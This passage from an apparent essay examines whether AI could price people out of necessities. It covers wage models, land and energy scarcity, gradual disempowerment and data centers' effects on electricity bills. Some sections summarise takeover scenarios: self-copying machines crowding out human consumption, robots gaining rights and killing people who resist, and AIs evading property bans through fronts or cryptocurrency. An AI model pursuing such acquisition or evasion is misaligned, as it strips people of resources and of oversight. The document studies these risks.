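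Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that wages and land rents together would still rise, as they do in the worked example. If total income starts at 100, wages make up 70 and rents 30. After the hundredfold rise in labor, with no better technology, human wages fall to about 18 and rents rise to about 754. People as a group are almost eight times richer, even without any income from the machines, but those who own no land have lost three-quarters of their income.

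### Would machines really be perfect substitutes?

Perfect substitution does much of the work in the pessimistic models. Trammell gives an example in which machines can produce everything without human help but people still add a little something of their own:

Y = (√machines + √people)²

With one unit each of machines and labor, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 10,000 units of machines and the same amount of labor, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101, about fifty times as high, but labor's share of income falls from half to 1 percent. Workers are disempowered in relative but not absolute terms, at least as long as nothing is in fixed supply.

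Trammell concludes that full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are very close substitutes for people and if doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output, as happens when land is scarce. Barnett commented that he had described almost exactly the same conditions and finds them fairly plausible.

Wages can also fall without a fixed factor, if capital moves away from uses that help workers. Suppose investors can put money into either tools for people or factories that run themselves. As the automatic factories improve, investors demand the same high return from tools, so only the most useful tools are worth making. Wages then fall toward zero because people have too little equipment to work with. Because of this possibility, Trammell suspects he may be more pessimistic about wages than Barnett. The outcome reverses if technology for human workers improves as fast as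 technology for automatic factories.

### Tasks that people keep for people

Korinek lists eight reasons why some human work might survive AGI. He expects four to fade, such as customers' distrust of machines and the time it takes to build enough of them. The other four may last longer. Believers may want a human priest, sports fans may prefer to watch human athletes, and patients may prefer a therapist who has felt pain. Humans may also be needed to decide what counts as good behavior by an AI.

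Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even when machines could technically do everything, if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people. Reserving tasks permanently also weakens their result about fixed factors, which assumes that the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains how even a mild taste for human work could matter. Someone with warehouses full of cars and clothes gains almost nothing from another car, and may well prefer a concert ticket. If machines make goods ever more plentiful while the number of performers stays the same, people could end up spending most of their money on performers.

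The essay nevertheless concludes that labor's share will probably fall toward zero. One main reason is that people have limited time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines provide much better ways to spend it, people might not attend even if the ticket were free. The other main reason is that inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because competitors introduced new drinks instead of endlessly copying old ones.

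The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 percent of the economy, and its wages account for less than 0.6 percent. The sector could grow a great deal and still employ only a small part of the workforce, and a few stars might earn most of the money. Reserved tasks are therefore a good reason to doubt that all wages will collapse, but they don't give much reason to expect that a typical worker could earn a living from them.

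### Can people get by on less land?

The assumption of fixed supply fits some resources much better than others. Korinek expects chips and robots to become cheap eventually, because factories can make more of them. Energy is harder to classify because fuel and sites for power stations are limited, but new technology such as nuclear fusion could greatly increase supply. Land is the clearest case of a fixed resource, although high prices encourage people to build upward, and machines might eventually settle beyond Earth.

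Technology can also reduce the amount of land a person needs. In the worked example, a tenfold reduction was just enough to keep the worker's wage from falling below the cost of living. That is a large reduction, but not unprecedented. American farmers now harvest roughly seven times as much maize per acre as in the 1930s. If AI speeds up research, it could bring better crops or food that needs no farmland. These advances would help much more than a general rise in productivity.

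But someone whose wage falls this year can't wait decades for better crops. Companies also might not work on cheaper food for people whose wages buy very little, since research, like grain, goes where buyers can pay. A cheap staple that richer people also eat would be an exception.

### Demand without a natural limit

Bowbrick's best objection to the outbidding explanation of the Bengal famine was that well-paid workers could not have eaten enough rice to starve so many others. Appetite does not limit how much computing a company buys. A company limited only by its budget will keep buying as long as each additional unit earns more than it costs.

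Forethought gives several examples of demand that might never run out. Some come from contests, where all that matters is having more than the other side. If attackers double the computing they use to break into a bank and the bank doubles its defenses, both use twice as much, but it may leave neither better off. Some people might also want to create happy artificial minds and value the billionth as much as the first. In principle, one such person who kept accumulating capital could eventually direct nearly all the spending in the economy.

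Not every contest works this way. In a lawsuit, more legal work is unlikely to change the verdict once both sides have made every reasonable argument. It is also unclear how many people would want to spend their fortunes on artificial minds.

Endless demand for computing does not automatically make land or energy scarce. In Song's model, where the automated sector uses no land, strong demand for that sector's products lowers land rents. Song also finds that a fixed stock of computing equipment can become almost worthless as each unit does more work, unless demand keeps reaching the limit of what the equipment can produce. Machine owners can outbid other people for land or electricity only if the machines need a lot of it and their use grows faster than their efficiency.

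If those conditions hold, increasing supply would help less than it does in a famine. When Bengal's record harvest came in at the end of 1943, the price of rice fell, because people who have enough to eat don't buy much more. In Korinek's model, doubling the supply of land or energy brings relief only until owners have built about twice as many machines, at which point wages and rents return to where they were.

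## If AI systems own nothing, who would be outbidding people?

Data centers are run by companies, and people own those companies. If a data center's electricity purchases make power too expensive for a poor household, that household has been outbid by other people, namely the company's shareholders and customers. On this view, an AI boom could cause entitlement failures, but they would come from ordinary inequality, so "human disempowerment" would be the wrong name for them.

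The objection describes the present well. Whether it will hold in a more automated economy depends on who receives the income from machines and what they spend it on.

### Three possible bidders

Rich people who own AI could outbid others without any change in the law. But they can personally consume only so much, as was true of the war workers in Bengal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but expects them to have no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

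Firms and funds that reinvest nearly everything are more serious rivals. They don't need new laws either, since a corporation can already own land, sign contracts and outlive its founders. Suppose people own all of an AI company that earns 100. It could still spend 98 on chips, power and land for more machines, and pay only 2 to its shareholders.

Such firms also tend to grow faster than others. Suppose two funds of equal size both earn 10 percent a year, but one pays out half of its earnings and the other pays out nothing. The second fund will have 91 percent of their combined wealth after 50 years and 99 percent after 100. Trammell argues that this process corrected itself in the past, because accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. If machines can replace workers completely, he expects nearly everything to end up with the people who were richest at the start, or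 their heirs, and among them with those who save the most.

Shareholders could still ask for their money, but they might not get it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that investors already have little control over managers, especially investors who own small pieces of many companies. Investors would have even less control over AI managers that work faster and understand the business better.

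*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarizes an extreme case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves too much, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from properly working ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Machines are a factor of production in this model, so the result does not depend on their owning anything. It also requires that people never become good enough at spotting mutants, even as human consumption collapses.

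AI systems could hold property only under new laws or through a way around the existing ones. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make AI agents legally accountable. The law could require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does, or it could treat agents as legal persons, as it treats corporations. In the second case, a court would need something to seize when an agent lost a lawsuit, so agents would have to hold assets in their own names. Lawmakers could therefore let AI systems own property just to make sure victims of AI errors are compensated.

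*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise called an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp. People listed in a public register would own it, but AIs would run it. Existing company law is an obstacle. Delaware, for example, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard an A-corp's money and computing power, because the AIs would need both to achieve any goal, and expect wasteful A-corps to go under. They see this as an advantage, since an agent with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. But the A-corps that survive could be the ones that keep buying machines rather than the ones that pay their human owners.

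Legal rights alone would not make AIs rich, because AIs would also have to earn more than they cost to run. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people can quickly build more computing power. This may push AI wages down to subsistence, as competition from machines does to human wages in Korinek's model, and leave AIs with nothing to save. But banning AIs from owning property might not work. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, AIs could hold cryptocurrency or find a person willing to act as a front.

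A tenant who can no longer afford the land has to move whichever of these bidders raised the price, but the possible remedies depend on the bidder. Shareholders may be able to make a firm pay out more, and voters can tax those shareholders if it does. An AI that owned itself would have no shareholders, so only taxes and regulation would remain.

### From losing influence to losing necessities

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that people in general could lose power without any AI seizing it. They discuss culture and the state as well as the economy. The economic part of their argument can be set out in six steps:

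1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, shopping and striking, and partly because they need human work.
2. AI does more and more of this work, and organizations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, people earn less and find it harder to correct institutions that stop serving them.
4. People's share of economic power therefore shrinks, even if they grow richer (relative disempowerment).
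5. AI systems compete with people for scarce land, energy and raw materials.
6. People may therefore become unable to afford necessities (absolute disempowerment).

Two figures support step 1. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of the income. Firms make what people want because people have money, which they get mainly because firms need workers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI able to replace labor would give societies less reason to care about people.

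Rulers' need for workers has at most protected those workers from mass starvation, because a regime that let them all starve would collapse. It has never guaranteed good treatment, as the history of slavery shows. The argument relies only on this minimal protection, which people would need if machines could outbid them.

Davidson thinks a premise is missing between steps 3 and 4. If people no longer earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. Competition does not force anyone to hand property to an AI, because a person can let AIs maximize profit unsupervised and still own the proceeds. Davidson therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. He guesses that if AIs reliably do what people want, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by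 misaligned AI.

He is right about who would hold the legal title. But he describes AIs that invest without supervision and compete to earn the most, which is very close to the fund that pays out nothing. Its human owner could be immensely rich on paper while nearly all the money went to machines. Most people could also suffer an entitlement failure while a few human owners remained powerful, so his objection is more reassuring for humanity as a whole than for people who own nothing.

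Getting from step 4 to step 6 also requires assuming that machines need large amounts of the same scarce resources as people. Kulveit and colleagues write only that AI systems "might" outcompete people for them. Beren accepts that people's share will shrink, but thinks they will probably live much better than today for a long time. He thinks people's long-run survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how much AIs' needs overlap with ours. AIs might find it easier to expand elsewhere than to price people out of energy.

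Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that markets might stop making goods for people because machines are better customers. This is less convincing as a separate danger. If people spend as much on bread as before while the machine economy grows a hundredfold, a bakery still sells as many loaves. It closes only if its customers become poorer, or if its flour, power or premises become too expensive, so the underlying danger is still either lower wages or competition for resources.

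### Solar panels on farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how such competition could kill almost everyone. It presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

In their scenario, robots become common in the late 2020s. People befriend them and start to see owning them as slavery, and more and more countries give some robots the same legal rights as humans. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and outnumber human voters. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Robots kill people who resist violently, and most other people die of hunger or pollution within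 a few years.

This story supplies the premise missing from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because in it the machines compete for the land on which people grow food. In a pure boom famine the food exists but other people eat it, whereas here farmers stop growing it because hungry people can't pay them enough. Sen's approach still covers this case, as it does when food leaves a district whose people can't pay for it.

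The scenario leaves out how the market for food would respond. As fields disappeared, food prices would rise and some farmers would go back to growing crops. Agriculture would vanish only if most people had almost nothing left to spend, so the scenario depends as much on the collapse of human incomes as on the machines' demand. Unless somebody took the land from its owners, they would also have received a great deal of money for it, so they would be the last to go hungry.

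By a rough calculation, the machine economy would need more than 20 times as much electricity as the world now uses to fill half the world's cropland with solar farms. This assumes about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and an output of about 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night, which is typical of a large solar farm. Electricity use would take about 80 years to reach that level if it kept growing at about 4 percent a year, close to the recent rate, or about 12 years at 30 percent. Developers could also cover deserts and poor pasture first, though some regions could lose their farmland much sooner than the world as a whole.

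### What the aristocrats owned

Some people don't mind a shrinking human share. Replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a commenter wrote that peaceful, gradual disempowerment is much less troubling if AI agents deserve some control over the future, as human children do.

A more common reply is that the economy is not zero-sum, so people might lose their dominance to AI and still live better than ever. Aristocrats, for example, owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance within a century or two, but many remained well off, and their descendants could buy medicines and comforts that no duke had in 1700.

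Beren uses the same history as a warning. He argues that if owning nearly all the capital had been enough to stay in control, the aristocrats would have owned the factories too.

The aristocrats owned the land, so they are a poor model for people who might lose access to necessities. Someone who rents a flat and lives on a wage has more in common with an evicted Highland tenant.

Beren's explanation of the aristocrats' decline also suggests that outbidding is less likely. He points out that a factory could produce vastly more than a farm on the same land, so the new industries could grow rich without paying most of their profits to landowners. If AI also needs little land, human landowners will lose influence, but their tenants need not be priced out. Tenants are in danger if AI needs a great deal of land, but landowners will then do very well. AI is therefore unlikely to ruin both groups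 through the land market.

### What ownership does in Sen's test

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why the future of AI should not be decentralized, with "plenty of human ownership." People were already copying the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, very cheaply. Cowen also sees no reason to expect AIs around the world to collude against humans. He notes that an individual has always been helpless against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite against one person.

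*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which is partly a reply to Cowen, answers that the argument does not involve collusion. That is certainly true of outbidding, as the boom town example showed. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because a person who owns what others are bidding for gains when the price rises.

Suppose a household earns 10 coins a day from work. Each day it needs 5 coins' worth of food and other goods, plus a plot of land to live on, which rents for 2 coins. Then demand from machines raises the rent to 10 coins. The table shows the ratio from Sen's test, where a value below 1 is an entitlement failure. The household's resources include the rental value of any land it owns.

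| Plots owned | Before the boom | Rent rises to 10 | Rent rises to 10 and the wage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 4 | 3.33 |

The boom ruins the tenant and enriches the landlord with five plots, even though both do the same work for the same pay. A family that owns only its home is safe while it has a wage, since it doesn't pay the higher rent, but it can't collect that rent without moving out. If it loses that wage, its home alone can't support it, and at this rent it would need to own at least one and a half plots.

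Shares in AI companies could provide similar protection, as long as their dividends or sale price rise as fast as the cost of necessities. Shares that pay no dividends and can't be sold would do little to help their owner buy food.

### Who owns land, houses and shares?

Ownership is much less widespread than wages. Trammell gives US figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent held no shares.

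Homes are more widely held. About two-thirds of American households own the home they live in, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell doubts that this will make them rich in an automated economy. Most of the value of a cheap house lies in the building or in being near other people, neither of which helps build robots. Land itself can be so cheap that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

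This hurts homeowners who hope to live off rising property values, but it helps tenants. If machines need little land in Kansas City, their demand for land is unlikely to raise rents there much. Montana pasture could become many times more expensive before a city family noticed any change in its rent, though the family might pay more for food.

If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks 0.95 is plausible for a fully automated economy, even before differences in saving widen the gap. In such an economy, humans could own everything while much of the population could afford very little. This supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated power more than Cowen's hope of widespread ownership.

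### Would ownership last?

Beren argues that people could lose their economic dominance even if they owned all the capital at the start. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and most of the gains go to newcomers. Buying a little of everything would solve this, but nobody can do that, because index funds leave out most young companies. Trammell also reports that private firms, which small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent now.

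Beren also thinks some wealth would inevitably go to AIs that trade on their own account. To prevent this, human owners would have to charge each AI the most it could pay. Feudal landlords came close to doing this to their tenants because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. In a new and fast-changing economy, an AI would often know better than its investors what an opportunity was worth, and could keep the value they didn't know to charge for.

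Even small losses add up. If people keep 99 percent of their share in each round of growth and lose the rest to AIs, they have 37 percent of their original share left after 100 rounds. If they keep only half each round, they have less than 1 percent left after seven. Beren thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new wealth today.

But the owners who replaced the aristocrats were other people. Wealth passes from humans to AIs only if AIs can keep what they earn, and Beren sees little direct economic reason to build AIs that work for themselves. He expects such AIs to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy, and he wants governments to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

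His calculation also assumes that nothing flows back. Suppose that in each round AIs gain a fraction *a* of people's share, while people recover a fraction *b* of the AIs' share through taxes or fees. People's share then settles at

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If AIs gain 1 percent each round and people recover 1 percent, people end up with half of all wealth. If people recover 5 percent, they end up with 83 percent. Their share goes to zero only if they recover nothing. Davidson thinks people could easily tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Whether governments would keep doing this and pass the money on to people is a political question.

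### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's tradition of job protection and social security might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party could control how fast companies adopt AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent," as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

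This criticism is particularly damaging to Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which robots gain the vote and fields disappear before people manage to stop either. Governments reacted much faster when rice became expensive in 2008.

Resistance is less certain to work against a slower loss. Jedlička concedes that machine breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. People whom machines have already replaced can't put pressure on their former employers by striking. People would therefore have more power to resist early on, when few of them had lost anything.

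Differences in national policy would not protect everyone either. A country that banned solar farms on its cropland could keep growing its own food, but developers might then bid for land in poorer countries with weaker rules. The rice export bans of 2008 similarly raised prices in other countries.

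## Have data centers made electricity unaffordable for households?

Electricity is a necessity that AI companies and households already buy from the same grids. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.5 percent of American electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier. In polls quoted in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the energy think tank NCEA, 28 percent of respondents blamed data centers for higher electricity prices in the summer of 2025, and 53 percent did a year later.

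If AI is starting to outbid people for necessities, electricity bills are a good place to look for evidence. So far, data centers have clearly raised *wholesale* prices, which suppliers pay generators. Their effect on *retail* prices, which households pay and which also cover the cost of the grid, is smaller and harder to measure.

### From a data center to a household bill

In most wholesale markets, the most expensive power plant running in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Suppose customers need 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour. One set of plants can supply 80 MWh at $20 each, a second set 40 at $40, and a third set 30 at $50. The second set fills the gap, so everyone pays $40 per MWh. If a data center then adds 25 MWh of demand, the third set has to start up, the price rises to $50, and the existing customers pay $1,000 more for the same electricity.

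Total payments to generators rise by $2,250 in this example, but generating the extra power costs only $1,050. The other $1,200 goes to the owners of the cheaper plants, much as higher rents go to landlords when demand for land grows. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that roughly half of the increase in payments to generators that data centers have caused is a transfer of this kind.

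Some regions also hold *capacity auctions*, which pay plant owners for promising to be available when demand peaks. If demand grows faster than the number of plants, the auction price can jump long before anyone runs short of power. Suppliers pass the cost on to their customers, including those who live far from any data center.

New customers may also need new power lines and substations. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centers paid 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in grid costs tied to their growth in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). The remaining $5.13 billion fell largely on residents. Spread over all roughly 130 million American households, that would be about $40 each, but the study covers only four large grids, so the households on them would have paid more.

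A new customer can also lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid. Suppose a utility sells 10 million MWh a year, buys power at $50 per MWh and has fixed costs of $600 million, or $60 per MWh. Its average rate is $110 per MWh. Then data centers buy another 2 million MWh and push the wholesale price up to $55. The new average rate depends on how much the utility has to spend on new equipment.

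| Added fixed costs per year | Fixed cost per MWh | Power per MWh | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $52.50 | $55 | $107.50 |
| $60 million | $55 | $55 | $110 |
| $150 million | $62.50 | $55 | $117.50 |

Retail rates can therefore fall even when wholesale prices rise. More generally, according to Watten and colleagues, as long as nothing prevents new construction, rates fall if serving one more unit of demand, including the cost of the plants needed to keep supply reliable, costs less than the current average.

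A household buys as much electricity as it wants at a rate approved by a regulator or fixed in a retailer's contract, rather than bidding against data centers. Data centers usually pay a different rate, so regulators can decide to some extent who pays for growth. In the boom-town example, an extra coin from any buyer immediately raised the price of food for everyone, but a household may not notice higher wholesale electricity prices until its contract ends or the utility's next rate increase takes effect.

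### Wholesale prices have risen

Kay and colleagues used a computer model of American power plants to estimate which ones would have run each hour without data centers. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, found that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide and might raise them by 20 to 50 percent by 2028. It assumed that power flows between regions would have been the same without data centers. The October revision, which lets 23 regions trade with one another, puts the national increase at 6.9 percent by 2025, higher than the March estimate, and 12.3 percent by 2028, lower than the March forecast.

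The increases vary a lot by region. In northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, the revised estimate is 15 percent. In the March version, Texas had the second most data centers, but they had added less than $1 per MWh there, which Kay and colleagues attribute to how quickly Texas was building power plants. Link 2 of the argument about AI, that supply does not keep up, therefore held in Virginia but failed in Texas. But the Cornell study found that data centers raised wholesale prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by nearly 17 percent in 2025, so supply in Texas may no longer be keeping up, or may not be keeping up where data centers cluster.

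Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California compared prices before and after data centers opened. NCEA's brief, which Hiatt co-wrote, reports their results. Across 55 wholesale zones in about 30 states, prices rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center arrived, mostly because more expensive plants had to run. At individual points on the Californian grid, the cost of congested power lines rose by $1.45 to $2.30.

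About half of a retail electricity price pays for energy, so Kay and colleagues assume that an increase in wholesale prices eventually raises retail prices by half that percentage. Their 6.9 percent wholesale increase would therefore add about 3.5 percent to a household's bill, before counting any change in fixed costs.

### Did retail prices rise as well?

Watten and colleagues find that data centers made household electricity slightly cheaper. They had to account for how companies choose where to build. If companies prefer states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, data centers will appear to lower prices even if they have no effect. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, an institute funded largely by the power industry.

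The study uses a 1947 map of planned interstate highways to estimate how data centers affect electricity rates. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables, so states with more miles of highway in the original plan now have more data centers. The planners did not have 2024 electricity rates in mind. If, after controlling for population and economic output, the plan affects today's rates only through data centers, then differences in rates between states with more and fewer planned highways show the effect of data centers.

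Doubling a state's data center capacity cut residential rates by an estimated 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 12.1 percent). (Taken literally as an elasticity, the study's coefficient implies a cut of about 2.4 percent.) For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimate is half as large.

This is decent evidence against a large increase in rates before 2025, but weaker evidence for a fall. Highways also attract warehouses and factories, which might spread the cost of the grid over more sales too. Because the highway plan never changes, the method has to compare different states in the same region instead of following each state over time. When Watten and colleagues followed states over time, without using the highway plan, the fall was only about a tenth as large. They also found no effect when they checked year-to-year changes, which they interpret as a sign that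 the savings take time to arrive.

Other studies find small increases:

- Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used utility data from 2010 to 2024. According to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), they found that the arrival of data centers raised prices by 2.1 percent for households and 2.7 percent for customers overall.
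- Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They compared actual prices with an estimate of what prices would have been without the data centers added between 2020 and 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports an increase of $1.70 per MWh for households, about 4 percent of the total rise in their prices, and $5.40 for industry, about 15 percent of the rise.
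- Ryu and Hiatt found that when a utility's data center capacity doubled, residential prices were 0.62 percent higher. They describe this as an association, because fast-growing places may attract data centers and have rising prices for other reasons.
- Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, whose work Georgia Tech describes, looked at counties before and after their first data center opened. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review paid for by the Data Center Coalition, summarizes their result as a small average increase in a subset of counties.

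The 4 percent figure from Harvard and Pennsylvania is data centers' share of the increase in household electricity prices, not the amount by which bills rose. If $1.70 was 4 percent of the increase, prices rose by about $42 per MWh in total, and the other $40 or so had other causes. In California, for example, average prices rose by nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of the cost of wildfires, and data centers had little to do with it.

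Two studies of smaller areas found no clear effect. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) followed household bills in 22,834 ZIP code areas across 24 states from 2014 to 2024 and found no robust rise in places where a data center had opened. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* used access to fiber-optic routes to predict where data centers would be built. Electricity prices rose in those counties, but the estimate lost statistical significance when the researchers compared only counties within the same state.

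### Why the answers differ

Some of these results don't really conflict. Kay and colleagues consider what would happen if the data centers vanished but every power plant stayed, which would lower prices because the same plants would serve fewer customers. But some of those plants exist because their owners expected data centers to need power. Watten and colleagues allow for this by comparing states that have had years to build. The first method is better for measuring the effect of a sudden surge in demand, and the second is better for steady growth that suppliers saw coming.

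The local studies have a different limitation, because neighboring towns served by the same utility generally pay the same rate. If a data center in one town raises bills in both, comparing the towns won't reveal the increase. Comparing whole states helps, but it still misses nationwide effects, such as a rise in the price of natural gas. Watten and colleagues think data centers' effect on gas prices was small up to 2024, when they accounted for about 2 percent of American gas use.

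Most of the studies that find little or no effect on households use data that end in 2024. Electricity prices rose about as fast as general inflation from 2021 to 2024, but in 2025 they rose by 2.5 percent on top of inflation (Storrow, 2026, *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*). Data centers may not have caused that change, but studies that stop in 2024 can't rule out that they did.

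The studies also disagree about which types of utility are affected, which is harder to explain. The MIT researchers found the largest increase, 5.6 percent for customers overall, at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives, which their customers own. Ryu and Hiatt found increases mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and no significant effect at investor-owned ones. The studies cover similar years but may be measuring different things, since one looks at the arrival of data centers and the other at growth in their capacity. It is also quite possible that in at least one study, the apparent effect of data centers comes from some other difference between utilities.

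CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports the Cornell study's finding that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs. Cooperatives serve much of rural America, so this finding is more consistent with Ryu and Hiatt's result than with MIT's.

The type of data center may matter too. Rana, Kaps and Netessine found no discernible price increase from centers owned by the largest technology companies, but they did find one from centers that rent space to other businesses. Netessine held a part-time research post at Amazon until April 2026, although the study received no funding from the companies involved.

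### PJM, where supply has fallen behind

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, stretching from New Jersey to Illinois and including northern Virginia. Its capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2024 set a price of about $29 per megawatt per day in most of the region. In the next auction, the price was about $270. E3 attributes about half of that jump to growth in demand, mostly from data centers. The data center industry paid for E3's review, so E3 had little reason to exaggerate the industry's effect on prices. Retirements of old plants and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

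According to computeheatrate's *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, consecutive later auctions hit an administrative price cap of about $333, and PJM fell short of its reliability target for the first time, by 6,623 megawatts. The price would have been higher without the cap. The region's independent market monitor, quoted in Keel Infrastructure's *Digital Power Weekly* (2026), found that the total wholesale cost of power was 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that the capacity component had risen 398 percent. The total also reflects fuel prices and winter weather, so data centers caused only part of the increase.

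If its supplier passed on the full cost, a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the grid is busiest would have paid about $26 a year for capacity at the first price, $246 at the second and $304 at the cap. If growth in demand caused half of the first jump, it would have added about $110 a year to the household's bill. That is several times the increase found in the nationwide retail studies, but most of them could not have detected it because the higher price took effect only in June 2025.

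People in some PJM states have more protection than people in others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group note that utilities that own their power plants can supply themselves instead of buying capacity at auction. New Jersey's utilities mostly can't. Even there, Tuvel (2026) says in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* that the research so far shows data centers are "mostly not yet" raising household bills.

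Several constraints kept high prices from quickly bringing in new supply. A new gas-fired plant needs a turbine, and Watten and colleagues cite waits of up to seven years for one. Transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has held up approvals for wind and solar projects. Watten and colleagues warn that such constraints could reverse the fall in rates they found. Although power plants aren't a fixed factor in the earlier models' sense, they can behave like one for several years.

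### What could happen by 2030?

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if Texas connected all 371 of its announced data center projects by 2030. Together, the projects would draw 38.9 gigawatts almost constantly, on a grid where demand ranged from 35 to 85 gigawatts in the summer of 2023. The researchers calculated the cheapest mix of new plants, batteries and power lines to serve the projects, then estimated the cost to households.

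In the main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. Making data centers pay for the lines they need would leave most of the increase in place, because their demand would still raise wholesale prices for everyone else.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. It ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used. It falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centers. It rises to 1.87 cents if data centers don't count toward the total over which Texas spreads its transmission costs, even with the same plants and lines. Higher wholesale prices add 0.67 cents if Texas connects a quarter of the announced load, 0.76 cents at three-quarters and 1.12 cents at the full amount, so the increase isn't proportional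 to the load.

Zhou and colleagues present these figures as modeled effects rather than forecasts because many announced projects will never open and the model covers only May to October, when Texans use the most power. Retailers would absorb the higher cost for Texans on fixed-price contracts until those contracts came up for renewal.

HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes research on a worse case, in which the planned data centers open without new power plants to supply them. Losses to the rest of the economy stay below 0.1 percent of national output, but two-thirds of them fall on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20 to 40 percent.

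Households could also face higher bills if the expected data centers never open. A utility that built power plants and lines to serve them would still have to pay for the construction, and it would have fewer sales to spread the cost over. For this reason, some states now require large customers to sign long contracts or pay minimum bills.

### The test for a poor household

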